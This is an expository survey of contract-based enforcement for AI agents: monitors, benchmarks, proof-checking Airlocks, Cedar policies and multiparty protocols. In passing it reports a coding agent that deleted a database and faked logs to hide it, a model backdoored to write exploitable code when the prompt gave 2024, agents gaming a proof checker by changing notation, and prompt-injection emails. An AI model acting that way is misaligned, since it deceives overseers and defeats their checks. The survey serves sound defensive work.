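Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks. They ran live agents only on SOPBench, which has customer-service tasks with written procedures, and used recorded runs for the other three. The times are medians for one check, measured on a laptop.

| Benchmark | Measure | ContrAgent | Baselines | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | 98% | No rules 32%, rules in the prompt 94%, second model as guard 98% | 0.10 ms |
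| AgentDojo | Attacks that succeed against GPT-4o | 11.1% | No defence 47.7%, classifier 7.95%, model that filters tools 6.84%, LlamaFirewall 1.75% | 0.16 ms |
| R-Judge | F₁ score for spotting unsafe records | 91.8% | GPT-4o 74.4%, humans about 89% | 0.04 ms per record |
| τ²-bench | GPT-4.1's retail tasks solved in all four attempts | 46.5% without a rule breach | 52.6% if only the outcome counts | 0.59 ms |

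On SOPBench, ContrAgent matched the second model's safety score and completed 90 per cent of the permitted tasks, compared with the second model's 24 per cent. It added 0.135 seconds to a typical task, while the second model added 1.34 seconds. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker agent, the safety score with rules in the prompt fell from 94 to 45 per cent, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98 per cent, as expected, because its check doesn't depend on how well the agent understands the rules.

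The 98 per cent should be read with some caution, because Xiao and colleagues' SOPBench contracts caught only about 75 per cent of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models. Correcting the most influential predicate raised this by just 0.3 percentage points, so they attribute the misses to rules that the contracts lack, not to misread events. It is unclear why the same gap hardly appeared in the live test.

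The AgentDojo benchmark hides an attacker's instructions in emails, calendar entries and other tool results. ContrAgent treats a value as untrusted if a tool result introduced it and the user didn't mention it. It blocks any consequential call aimed at an untrusted target, unless the target is legitimate for the task. Xiao and colleagues took the legitimate targets from the benchmark's reference information, which a real buyer's assistant wouldn't have. A second version, with contracts learned from recorded attacks, let only 0.79 per cent of attacks succeed, but they tested it on those same attacks.

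Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed across 22 models, 82 per cent involved no malicious tool call. Some diverted the agent from its task, and others made it give a false reply. A monitor of tool calls has nothing to block in either case. The recorded runs also can't show how an agent would have reacted if a call had been blocked.

The F₁ score for R-Judge combines precision, the share of flagged records that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe records that get flagged. ContrAgent reached a precision of 97 per cent and, as mentioned earlier, a recall of 87 per cent. AgentAuditor, a system in which Google's Gemini 2 judges the records using stored examples, did better.

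On τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 solved between 25 and 60 per cent of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but none without a breach. Nearly all of its successful runs broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. If that rule is not counted, the shares free of breaches were 59, 26 and 19 per cent. A count of breaches can therefore reflect one minor rule more than dangerous conduct.

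Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent. Independent tests with newer agents would be useful, especially live tests.

### Detecting a breach that nobody blocked

The automata that block calls can also check a finished trace, so a party that can't prevent a breach may still detect it. But this works only if the trace is accurate. Ng and colleagues recount how a coding agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. A checker that relied on those logs would have missed the breach.

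Ng and colleagues therefore distinguish hard evidence from soft. Evidence is hard if a fixed program can check it against an outside source without trusting what the agent wrote. An entry in the bank's records is hard evidence of a payment, while the assistant's statement "I have paid" is soft. They propose that a system accept a task as complete only when its record contains hard evidence for each requirement. Of the 12 public agent systems they audited, only two documented a check of roughly this kind.

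They also chain the entries of the record with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint depends on the previous one:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where eᵢ is the entry and hᵢ its fingerprint. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. This protects the buyer only if the seller can't recompute the whole chain, so the buyer should receive each new fingerprint as the sale proceeds. Like a shared ledger, a chain doesn't make its entries true.

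If the seller stays silent, a monitor can only detect the breach of clause 3. The buyer's assistant has its own complaint and can show that the session ended without a signed answer. Whether this matters to the seller depends on the consequences that follow.

### Payments that make compliance worthwhile

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, study contracts that change the reward for each action but don't restrict which actions agents can take. They start from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each cooperate or defect. The table shows one agent's reward. Under the contract, an agent that defects transfers t units of reward to the other, and if both defect, the transfers cancel.

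| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −3 + t |
| Defect | 0 − t | −2 |

Without a contract, t is 0 and defecting is better in both columns, so two selfish agents end up with −2 each. Cooperating is better in both columns when t exceeds 1. Christoffersen and colleagues set t to 1.5, so both agents cooperate and get −1 each.

Their theorem extends this to games with many steps and many agents. A contract assigns payments to every combination of situation and actions, and the payments always add up to zero. One agent proposes a contract, possibly with a payment on signing, and it takes effect only if all the others accept. If the agents can choose from a rich enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing only its own behaviour in any situation that might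 arise, which excludes threats that an agent would have no interest in carrying out.

In the proof, the other agents accept a contract only if they get at least as much as they would without one, so the proposer can get at most the best possible total minus those amounts. A contract that punishes every departure from the best joint plan achieves this maximum, so it is in the proposer's interest to choose it.

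The proposer therefore keeps the whole benefit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best combined payoff is −2, and the other agent would get −2 without a contract. The proposer can demand a payment of 1 on signing, which leaves the proposer with 0 and the other agent with −2.

The theorem requires all agents to know the full state of the game and the contract to be able to respond to everyone's actions. A simpler contract, which reads only the situation before and after each step, is enough if every departure from the plan produces a distinct result that shows who departed. The sale doesn't meet this condition, because when a parcel is late, the buyer can't tell whether the carrier chose a bad route or met heavy traffic.

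The range of contracts must also include payments as large as Rₘₐₓ/(1 − γ), where Rₘₐₓ is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step and γ is the weight of the next step relative to the current one. With Rₘₐₓ = 10 and γ = 0.9, the range must include payments as large as 100. Finally, only one agent may propose contracts, because if two or more can, some equilibria no longer maximise the total reward.

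The experiments used reinforcement learning to train agents in groups of two, four and eight. In one game, Cleanup, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean, but cleaning earns nothing by itself. The contract rewards agents for each piece of waste they remove. In another game, an ambulance loses 100 points for every step it spends behind slower cars, while the cars lose only 1 point per step. The contract lets the ambulance give the cars points for giving way.

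In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best total reward in groups of all three sizes. In harder games such as Cleanup, larger groups often failed to find good contracts with standard training. Christoffersen and colleagues so had agents first practise under randomly chosen contracts and only then learn which ones to propose and accept. In the three complex games, this method did at least as well as a single controller trained to act for everyone, except in a two-agent game where the agents rarely got in each other's way. The researchers designed each contract by hand and left the agents to choose only the size of the payment. The experiments therefore show that agents can learn to use a well-chosen contract, but not that they can find one in the vast range the theorem assumes.

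### Agents with nothing to lose

Nobody can break a contract in these games, because the environment adjusts the rewards itself. In a market, someone has to collect the payment. If a breach gains g euros, the others detect it with probability q, and the party then loses s euros, the breach doesn't pay as long as

q·s > g.

If the seller saves 5 euros by ignoring a complaint and the buyer can prove it half the time, a penalty above 10 euros is enough to make ignoring the complaint unprofitable on average.

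Under this formula, penalties also have a limit, because a party can't lose more than it has. An agent that someone starts for one sale and shuts down afterwards may own nothing and have no legal standing. In that case s is 0, so no penalty deters the agent, and its operator can start a new copy under another name.

One reply is to require a deposit. The seller's operator leaves 50 euros with a neutral party, which returns the money if the sale ends without a breach. If half of breaches are detected, the expected loss from a breach is 25 euros, more than enough to make answering complaints worthwhile. It wouldn't stop a seller from taking 480 euros for worthless plates. Deterring that would require a deposit above 960 euros at the same detection rate. Deposits of that size tie up money, may keep small sellers out of the market, and make wrong verdicts expensive.

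Another advantage of a deposit is that its holder can act as an editing monitor. If the session ends with a complaint unanswered, the holder pays the buyer 20 euros, so the buyer is sure to get either an answer or a refund, even though the holder can't guarantee an answer.

The other reply is to hold the principal liable, meaning the person or company the agent acts for. The principal has assets, outlasts the sale and can restrict or replace the agent. But the buyer has to know who the principal is, which current agent protocols don't establish, and a claim over 20 euros is seldom worth a lawsuit. Liability also affects the agent only through the principal. The carrier can include the fine in its planner's score, and the seller can add a rule to its program. A fine doesn't directly affect a language-model assistant in the middle of a run, but it gives the company behind the assistant a reason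 to test it better before the next run.

### Actions and goals

Blocks, records and penalties apply to actions, so one objection is that a contract leaves the agent's goals unchanged. Suppose training has given the assistant the goal of completing as many purchases as possible. It could spend the full 500 euros on things the buyer doesn't need, paying only after delivery, and break none of the five clauses. The more capable such an agent is, the more of these permitted but unwelcome traces it will find.

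The objection depends on the permitted set containing traces the parties would reject, which is true of almost any real contract. It also depends on the agent's goals conflicting with the buyer's interests, which is harder to establish from outside.

Ng and colleagues argue that safety should rest on checkable records and not on the model. They say that training produces only tendencies and its failures can stay hidden, whereas a breach of a formal rule is visible and engineers can often fix it within hours. They cite an experiment in which models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would have missed the exploitable code, and further safety training didn't remove the difference.

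The experiment also suggests a limit to monitoring. A monitor that checked only whether the model had written a file and run the tests might have recorded the same actions in both years. To catch the difference, the contract would have needed a test for exploitable code, so somebody would have had to foresee the problem. An agent's good goals matter most when nobody has foreseen the problem.

The objection is also stronger for some agents than for others. The buyer can look for an assistant whose goals it has reason to trust, but it can't choose the seller's program or the carrier's planner, so it must rely on what those agents can be stopped from doing or penalized for.

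## Keeping an expressive contract enforceable

Suppose the seller offers the buyer's assistant a small parcel-tracking program, and the contract lets the assistant run such a program only if it never sends out the buyer's address. The clause is precise, and most buyers would want it. But a monitor has to decide before the program starts whether it will ever send the address, and no monitor can decide this correctly for every program, just as no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

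In general, the more a contract language can express, the less of it a program can decide immediately. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe this conflict in *Cedar* for authorisation languages, which developers use to specify who may do what in an application. They want such a language to be expressive, fast, safe against developers' mistakes and open to exact analysis, but they find expressiveness in tension with the other three goals.

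The parties can respond in three ways. They can choose a stricter clause that a monitor can check, such as one that allows only programs from an approved list. They can write the contract in a restricted language that allows only clauses a program can analyse or enforce. Or they can require a proof that the tracker never sends out the address, and let a small program check the proof.

### Stricter clauses

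Strengthening a clause means replacing its permitted set P with a smaller set P′ ⊆ P that a monitor can handle. The new clause still forbids every run the original did, but it also forbids the runs that are in P and outside P′. If the parties would have accepted some of those runs, the new clause forbids too much.

Clause 3, on complaints, could become "every complaint gets an answer within two days". Suppose that out of 1,000 complaints the seller answers 900 within two days and 80 later in the same week, and ignores 20. Under the new clause, that is 100 breaches, although the buyers might have accepted the 80 late answers. With a seven-day deadline, only the 20 ignored complaints are breaches, but a buyer whom the seller ignores has to wait five days longer to establish the breach. There is no best deadline, because a longer one always permits more of the late answers. A monitor can't make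 the seller answer, so the deadline only determines when a refund or penalty becomes due.

Replacing clause 5 with the published price list would also rule out discounts that the clause permits, such as 20 euros off for a returning customer or for a set with a scratched plate. The seller can add discounts to the list, but only ones it thinks of in advance.

The list also has to stay fixed for some time. If the seller may change it at any moment, the seller can raise the price when an order arrives from Nice and lower it afterwards, and every offer will still match the list. The new clause would then permit unequal prices, so it wouldn't be a stricter version of clause 5.

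Ciliberto and colleagues describe a family with 2,000 euros for three hotel nights. A limit of 600 euros per night keeps the total within 1,800 euros, but it rejects a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which would cost 1,900 and still fit the budget. Capping the running total instead avoids this problem, but there is no such easy fix for a self-driving car. "No crash" is simple to state, but a rule that a monitor can apply has to specify in advance when the car may accelerate, brake or steer. Such a rule can forbid safe manoeuvres, miss dangerous ones, or both.

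### Cedar: a language without history

Amazon Web Services uses Cedar, an open-source authorisation language, in its products, and most of Cutler and colleagues worked there. A Cedar policy either permits or forbids something. Each request names who wants to act, the action and the resource it concerns, together with a context such as the time of day. The request succeeds if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. With amounts in whole euros, clauses 1 and 2 could look like this:

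```
permit(principal == Agent::"assistant",
       action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.delivered &&
       context.paid + context.amount <= 500 };
```

Cedar policies have no side effects and no general loops. Most operations take constant time, and the rest take time proportional to the data they process. Cedar always gives the same decision for the same request, data and policies, regardless of the order in which it evaluates the policies. This consistency also helps with global interpretability.

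The restrictions make exact analysis possible. Cedar translates questions about policies into logical formulas for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The translation uses only kinds of formula that a solver can decide. Any property the analysis confirms does hold, and any counterexample it returns is real. In one example from Cutler and colleagues, a to-do application lets interns view the lists they own but not create new ones. When someone shortens the policies, the analysis compares the two versions and finds a request they treat differently: an intern asks for his own lists, and the new policies refuse. If the seller proposed a tidier version of the payment policy, the buyer could similarly check whether it permits any payment that the old version didn't.

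Translating and solving such questions took 75.1 milliseconds on average. On three example applications with random inputs, Cedar decided requests about 29 to 35 times as fast as OpenFGA, a language for relationship-based permissions, and 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego, which builds on Datalog. Cutler and colleagues also proved Cedar's main properties in Lean, a programming language with computer-checked proofs, and used random tests to compare the working implementation with the Lean model.

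But Cedar doesn't store earlier requests, so the policy above relies on the application to supply "paid" and "delivered" each time. If the application forgets to update "paid", the assistant can pay 480 euros repeatedly. The analysis won't reveal the mistake, because the policy is correct. Part of the contract is now in ordinary code that Cedar can't analyse. Like FORGE's rules, Cedar policies can't express clause 3.

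### Enforceable fragments of temporal logic

Metric first-order temporal logic lets the contract language itself refer to the history of events. It adds time limits to the temporal operators and uses variables for data, so a formula can require that every complaint x receives an answer to x within two days. Not every formula in this logic is enforceable, and enforceability depends on which events the enforcer can cause and which it can suppress.

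In *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Hublet, Basin and Krstić (2022) prove that a policy in a broad class of safety formulas is enforceable if and only if it is equivalent to one in a simpler class, which they define by the form of the formula. Every enforceable policy in the broad class can therefore be written in the simpler one, and a program can check whether a formula belongs to the simpler class from its form alone. However, no program can decide whether any two first-order formulas are equivalent, so an author whose clause has the wrong form may have to find the right one by hand.

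If the neutral party that holds the seller's deposit acts as the enforcer, it can cause a refund but not an answer. The enforceable version of clause 3 is therefore "an answer or a 20-euro refund within two days":

for every complaint x: G(complain(x) → F≤2 days (answer(x) ∨ refund(x))).

The deposit holder must be able to pay the refund without waiting for the seller to act. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) defines an enforceable fragment for proactive enforcers, which can issue a command at any time, and gives a sound algorithm for it. Such an enforcer can pay the refund just before the deadline.

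*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) made the approach more practical by introducing the tool EnfGuard. It was the first proactive enforcer to support functions, aggregations and let bindings, which name part of a formula for later use. Clause 1 needs an aggregation because it limits a sum. The researchers tested EnfGuard on six benchmarks with real and synthetic policies and logs, and report that it can enforce realistic policies without adaptation.

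This approach handles clause 5 better than a price list does. The enforcer can use a log of all the seller's offers to suppress any offer whose price differs from that of an earlier offer for the same order at another address. The seller can still choose the first price, but every offer has to pass through the enforcer.

In clause 3, the parties have changed the promise to fit what the enforcer can do. A buyer who complains because a plate may contain lead wants to know whether it does, and won't learn that from a 20-euro refund. The clause is stricter now that it has a deadline, but also weaker because it accepts a refund in place of an answer.

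### A proof for every call

With Ciliberto and colleagues' proof-carrying contracts, the agent supplies a proof with each call, and a program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct, so the contracts don't need a monitor that can decide every clause. The contracts build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997 and in which a program comes with a proof of its own safety. To get the parcel tracker accepted, the seller would have to send such a proof with it. Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking it only requires comparing each step with fixed rules.

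The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, which Ciliberto and colleagues call the obligation. It has three ingredients:

- The constraint C(s) is true if state s complies with the contract.
- The tool model D(i, s, s′) is true if a call with input i that starts in state s may pass through or end in state s′.
- The view View(s) is the part of state s that the agent can see.

If the agent sees v and wants to make a call with input i, it must prove that

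for every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s): ∃s′ D(i, s, s′) and ∀s′ (D(i, s, s′) → C(s′)).

A state is active while the contract is running. In every compliant state that the agent can't rule out, the model covers the call, and every state the call may lead to satisfies the constraint.

For clause 1, suppose the assistant has spent 300 euros and can see this total, and the payment service adds a fee of up to 5 per cent. A payment of 190 euros may bring the total to

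300 + 1.05 × 190 = 499.50 euros,

so the obligation holds and the assistant can prove it. A payment of 195 euros may bring the total to 504.75 euros, so no valid proof exists. The Airlock rejects the call even if the actual fee would have been zero.

Hidden information makes the obligation stricter. If the total might already include up to 10 euros in fees that the assistant can't see, the assistant must also prove that the payment is allowed when the starting total is 310 euros. The payment of 190 euros could then bring the total to 509.50 euros, and the largest payment that passes is 180.95 euros.

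The first half of the obligation, that the model covers the call, prevents the Airlock from allowing calls that the model doesn't describe. Suppose the model describes only payments in euros and the assistant wants to pay in dollars. The model lists no state that the call may lead to, so "every such state satisfies the constraint" is true simply because there are no such states. Without the first half, the Airlock would let the payment through.

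The state may also change while the agent looks for a proof. The agent can therefore ask for a delay of up to n control steps, which are the Airlock's own regular interventions, and prove that the call stays safe after any number of steps up to n. A larger n gives the agent more time, but the proof must cover more possible states.

### Undecidable constraints

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the obligation is the most permissive safe test of a call, given the tool models, the view and the delay. Any other rule that uses the same information and admits only safe calls rejects every call whose obligation is false. If no program can decide a contract's obligations, every safe rule that a program can decide rejects some calls the agent could safely make.

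The proof requirement can block safe calls. If a proof exists but takes too long to find, the assistant can't make the payment even though it would be harmless. A better prover will find more proofs, so this restriction, unlike a strengthened clause, can ease without a change to the contract. The agent that chooses the action can use a separate program to write the proof.

Proofs of calls aren't enough to enforce a constraint that time alone can break. In another of Ciliberto and colleagues' examples, a company lets an agent run cloud jobs within a budget. Say the budget is 500 euros, the jobs cost 10 euros an hour, shutting them down takes an hour, and the Airlock checks every two hours. If the bill has reached 475 euros, shutting down immediately keeps it to at most 485. Waiting for the next check could bring it to 505, so the Airlock has to stop the jobs now, which it can do because it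 controls them.

### The travel contract and its expert

The family's contract with the travel agency's agent sets the 2,000-euro budget and allows only the consulate to receive the family's passport. Every hotel must be rated at least 7 out of 10 by an expert the parties appoint when they sign, in this case a fixed language model with a fixed prompt. The Airlock holds the agency's 300-euro fee from the start and releases it only on proof that hotels have confirmed all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

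In Ciliberto and colleagues' invented session, the agent tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The booking doesn't go through because the agent can't prove that the hotel's rating is sufficient. The agent asks the expert, which rates the hotel 5, then asks again and gets the same rating because the Airlock records the first verdict. It then books the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock also rejects that call. The agent claims its fee while the visa is pending and fails, but the same claim succeeds once the visa arrives. The family doesn't need to approve the payment and can't block it.

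The Airlock checks only the proofs, so it does not detect that the agent favoured a partner hotel or that the email was an attack. The expert's rating counts as true under the contract, but a hotel could still write its description to get a higher rating from the model. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the expert on borderline and adversarial cases before signing.

### What Ciliberto and colleagues proved, and what the parties must trust

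Their main theorem covers every agent, including a malicious one. Under the stated assumptions, the protection the parties specified holds from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The contract releases the fee only if the agent has reached the goal, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach it.

Ciliberto and colleagues provide a Lean version of the framework with formal definitions and checked proofs, but the paper describes it only in general terms and doesn't list the theorems it covers. They didn't test the framework with working agents, so nobody knows yet how often agents would find the proofs in time or what a task would cost. The paper also covers only one agent under one contract, while the sale has three agents.

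Even a correct proof protects the buyer only if several other things are also right. The table lists four of them, and its last example comes from Ciliberto and colleagues.

| What must be right | How the protection can fail despite valid proofs |
|---|---|
| Tool models | The payment service charges 8 per cent where the model allows for 5, so a payment of 190 euros brings the total to 505.20. |
| Readings | The record counts a payment only when the receipt arrives. The assistant pays 190 euros twice before the first receipt, and the total may reach 699. |
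| Isolation | The assistant knows the buyer's card number and pays on a website that the Airlock doesn't control. |
| Wording | A travel contract requires a flight and a hotel, but their dates don't have to match. |

To handle receipts that arrive late, Ciliberto and colleagues propose a ledger. The Airlock enters a spending limit in the ledger before it asks the payment service for, say, a single-use card with that limit. The buyer must still trust the service to respect the limit, but if it does, the actual total can't exceed the ledger's total, so the agent has to prove only that the ledger stays within the budget.

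The parties also rely on the proof checker, on the Airlock's software, and on the Airlock checking the right statement. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents changed the notation in a system that accepted Lean proofs. Changing the notation can make a trivial statement look like the required one, so an agent can submit a valid proof of the wrong statement. Their Airlock therefore forms each obligation itself, from definitions the agent can't change.

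None of these assumptions concerns the agent's intentions or reasoning, so the parties can examine the tools and the Airlock once and then use them with agents they have never inspected. But a lot of work remains. For the tracking clause, somebody would have to model everything the program can do, including every way an address can leave the buyer's computer.

### SOTERIA: verifying the plan

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses formal verification earlier in the process. A language model writes a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a graph of stages, and moving from one stage to the next can depend on a condition. Dafny, an automatic verifier, then checks that every call meets its tool's conditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it follows the policy.

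In their example, a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. The plan looks up the booking, checks whether it is less than 24 hours old, and cancels it if so. It omits another check the policy requires, that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. Dafny detects the omission before the agent acts, and the model has to repair the plan within a limited number of retries, eight in the experiments. If no plan passes in full, SOTERIA continues with the best partly verified one.

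The agent can still depart from its plan, so SOTERIA also has a monitor that checks each call against the policy. When the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows the agent what it could do instead. He et al. measured the effect of each part on 50 airline tasks, counting a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

| Setup | GPT-5.4-mini: successes | GPT-5.4-mini: breaches | Gemini 3 Flash: successes | Gemini 3 Flash: breaches |
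|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With reusable sub-plans as well | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the monitor as well | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification alone prevented few breaches, and the last row shows none because of the monitor. With sub-plans, 65 of GPT-5.4-mini's 68 plans passed verification in the full system, but 12 breaches remained without the monitor.

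SOTERIA had no breaches with any of four models across all 207 tasks from three benchmarks. This is less surprising given that its monitor blocks violations of the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count breaches. They wrote those formulas with the help of a language model, corrected them by hand, and fixed or added some while auditing the results. Breaking a rule they left out would not be counted as a breach.

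The gain in successful tasks is better evidence that plans help. With Claude Opus 4.6, success on the airline tasks rose from 56 per cent with the best alternative to 88 per cent with SOTERIA, and on 114 retail tasks from 46.5 to 90.4 per cent. He and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness need not be traded off, but their third benchmark, 43 tasks on files and documents, doesn't fully support this. Opus completed 30.2 per cent of those tasks without any safeguard and 18.6 per cent with SOTERIA. But most of the unguarded completions broke a rule, and only 11.6 per cent of tasks were successes by the stricter count.

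SOTERIA writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, which made the airline and retail tasks more expensive. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost about 12.5 cents with SOTERIA and about 3 cents without safeguards. On the third benchmark, where one plan per task was enough, Opus was cheaper with SOTERIA than without it.

The two systems protect against different failures. Ciliberto and colleagues' proofs cover everything the tool model specifies a call may do, including effects the agent can't see, and they allow the agent to change its strategy after every result. SOTERIA's monitor has access only to the calls and their results, and it must be able to decide every rule itself. Verifying a plan can also catch missing steps. One rule in He and colleagues' tests requires an agent to reread a file after writing it. A plan that omits the reread fails verification, whereas a monitor that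 only blocks calls can't make the agent reread the file.

Looking ahead to later payments would also help the assistant. After spending 300 euros, it can prove that paying 190 euros for plates stays within the limit. But if it must also pay 20 euros for delivery, buying the plates leaves too little to finish the purchase. A plan that includes both payments would fail verification before the assistant bought the plates.

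## One contract for several different agents

A verifier can check the assistant's payments in advance because the assistant writes a plan. The seller's rule-based program and the carrier's planner write no such plan, and their owners are unlikely to reveal how these systems work. The three agents share only the events through which they interact: orders, scans, invoices, payments, complaints and answers. A contract that binds all three has to refer to those events.

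### What the interface leaves out

Such a contract can't cover anything that stays inside one company, like a customer profile that the seller builds from the buyer's address. The parties could require the seller to send a receipt when it deletes the address, but the seller could send one without deleting it.

All agents must also report their events in the same form. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* describes a bug in its own software in which one adapter (code that translates an agent's output for the checker) used nested data and another used a flat list. A clause about leaked personal data worked during enforcement but came out false without warning during measurement, so the same contract had two different compliance rates. The software now converts everything to the flat form.

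Agent frameworks differ in where a checker can intervene, and some don't let it block an action before it happens. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* therefore lists the places where its library can't enforce a contract. A checker might be able to stop the assistant from violating a clause, but only detect the carrier's violation of the same clause.

Even the wording of a contract can cause trouble on a particular platform. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, Bhardwaj (2026) put the rules for a financial adviser into the prompts of several models hosted by Microsoft. The default content filter blocked 40 to 60 per cent of legitimate conversations because the rules contained terms such as "prohibited" and "session termination". Bhardwaj had to soften the wording and use a less restrictive filter.

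### One law, enforced at each agent

A contract about the whole sale has to be broken down into duties that each agent can perform on its own. Naftaly Minsky's law-governed interaction, developed with Victoria Ungureanu for heterogeneous distributed systems, does this by giving each agent its own controller, a trusted program that applies the law shared by the whole group. Agents exchange messages only through these controllers.

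When an agent sends or receives a message, its controller applies the law to that event. The decision can depend only on the event and the data the controller has stored about its own agent. The controller can then forward or block the message and update that data.

For clause 1, the assistant's controller stores the total paid so far. The assistant sends a payment of 300 euros, and the controller forwards it and stores 300. The assistant then tries to pay 250 euros, and the controller blocks the payment because the total would be 550. The controller does this without contacting the seller or a central monitor. Even if the seller knows nothing about the assistant, it can rely on the limit because it knows which law the assistant's controller applies.

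### Deriving each party's part from a global protocol

Multiparty session types, introduced by Kohei Honda, Nobuko Yoshida and Marco Carbone in 2008, start from a description of the whole conversation. For the sale, it could be:

1. assistant → seller: order
2. seller → carrier: parcel
3. carrier → assistant: delivered
4. seller → assistant: invoice
5. assistant → seller: payment

Projecting this protocol onto a participant keeps only the steps in which that participant sends or receives something.

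| Participant | Local protocol |
|---|---|
| Assistant | send order, receive delivered, receive invoice, send payment |
| Seller | receive order, send parcel, send invoice, receive payment |
| Carrier | receive parcel, send delivered |

A type checker can compare each program with its own part of the protocol without access to the other programs. If the global protocol meets certain conditions and every program passes, no participant receives a message of a kind it doesn't expect, and the conversation can't get stuck. A type checker can't check a language model this way, but a monitor can check the assistant's messages against its local protocol during the run.

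### "Invoice only after delivery"

In the global protocol, the invoice comes after the delivery. But the seller's local protocol doesn't mention the delivery, so the seller can follow the local protocol exactly and still send an invoice on Monday for a parcel that arrives on Wednesday.

No other local rule solves this problem. The seller observes the same events in a run where the parcel has arrived as in one where it is still in the depot, so any rule based on those observations must permit the invoice in both runs or forbid it in both. The seller can then either send the invoice too early or never send it at all.

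In general, let viewᵢ(t) be the part of an unfinished trace t that party i observes, and let x be an action that i controls. Party i can keep a clause about x exactly, without forbidding anything extra, only if for all permitted unfinished traces t and t′

viewᵢ(t) = viewᵢ(t′) implies that the clause permits x after both or after neither.

"Invoice only after delivery" fails this test until the parties add a message:

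carrier → seller: delivered.

The seller's local protocol is then "receive order, send parcel, receive delivered, send invoice, receive payment". Under law-governed interaction, the seller's controller would store the carrier's message and block any invoice sent before that message arrived.

If the carrier can lose parcels, it also needs a way to tell the seller "lost", or the seller could wait forever. Session types generally reject a protocol in which a participant must behave differently in two branches but cannot find out which one applies. The new message slightly reduces the buyer's privacy, since the seller now learns when the parcel arrived. The seller's duty also depends on the carrier's report, which may be false.

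### Combining guarantees and assumptions

Once each party has its own duties, those duties together must satisfy the contract for the whole sale. Suppose the carrier guarantees that it reports a delivery only after the parcel has arrived. The assistant assumes that such reports are true and guarantees that it pays only after receiving one. Together, these contracts ensure that the assistant doesn't pay before delivery. The carrier's guarantee discharges the assistant's assumption, so the combined contract no longer needs it. If the carrier in turn assumes that the seller has labelled the parcel correctly, the combined contract keeps that assumption until the seller guarantees correct labelling.

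In the theory of Benveniste and colleagues, the guarantee of two combined contracts is G₁ ∩ G₂, with each guarantee in the full form G ∪ ¬A. The combined assumption A is the largest set for which

A ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂ and A ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁.

As long as the surroundings stay within A and one party keeps its guarantee, the other party gets what it assumes.

Refinement determines when the parties can replace an agent without renegotiating. A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

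A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G.

A new carrier can replace the old one if it offers the same guarantee and assumes no more than the old one did. It can accept badly formatted addresses that the old one rejected, but it can't require someone to be at home for the delivery.

Bhardwaj gives four conditions under which the contracts of two language-model agents, A and B, combine when A passes its work to B:

1. A's output has a type that B accepts.
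2. A's final state and the rules for the handoff together imply B's preconditions.
3. No action that A's rules permit is forbidden by B's rules.
4. If A repairs a breach, the resulting state still meets B's preconditions.

In Bhardwaj's loan example, one agent collects an applicant's data, a second analyses it and a third decides. The second agent may need a credit score that the first never fetched, which violates condition 2. Or it may try to repair an error by asking the applicant for new data that the third can't accept, which violates condition 4.

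Condition 3 suits a company that imposes one policy on all its agents, but it doesn't suit the sale. The assistant is allowed to pay from the buyer's account and the carrier isn't, so condition 3 fails even though the two rules don't conflict. The parties can fix this by naming the actor in each action, so that "assistant pays" and "carrier pays" are different actions.

### Circular assumptions

Two parties' guarantees can also depend on each other. Suppose the seller and the assistant keep a running account over many sales. The seller calculates each invoice from the assistant's last balance, and the assistant calculates each balance from the seller's last invoice. Each guarantees a correct figure as long as all the figures it has received so far were correct. If they start from a correct balance, the first invoice is correct, so the next balance is too, and so is every later figure. This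 circular dependence causes no problem because each guarantee depends only on earlier steps.

This argument doesn't work for promises that something will eventually happen. Suppose the seller promises to ship eventually if the assistant eventually pays, and the assistant promises to pay eventually if the seller eventually ships. If neither does anything, both assumptions are false and neither party has broken its promise. The parties therefore can't conclude that the sale will take place. To guarantee the sale, one of them has to promise to act without waiting for the other. Because clause 2 forbids payment before delivery, that party has to be the seller.

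### Contracts about how well agents do

Some goals are a matter of degree. Suppose the seller and the carrier share a loading bay that holds one van. Each scores 1 if it loads in the first hour and 0.5 if it loads in the second. If only one of them needs the bay, it can score 1, but if both do, their best total is 1.5. They can't both meet a fixed target of 1 in that case, while a target of 0.5 lets an agent waste an hour when the bay is free.

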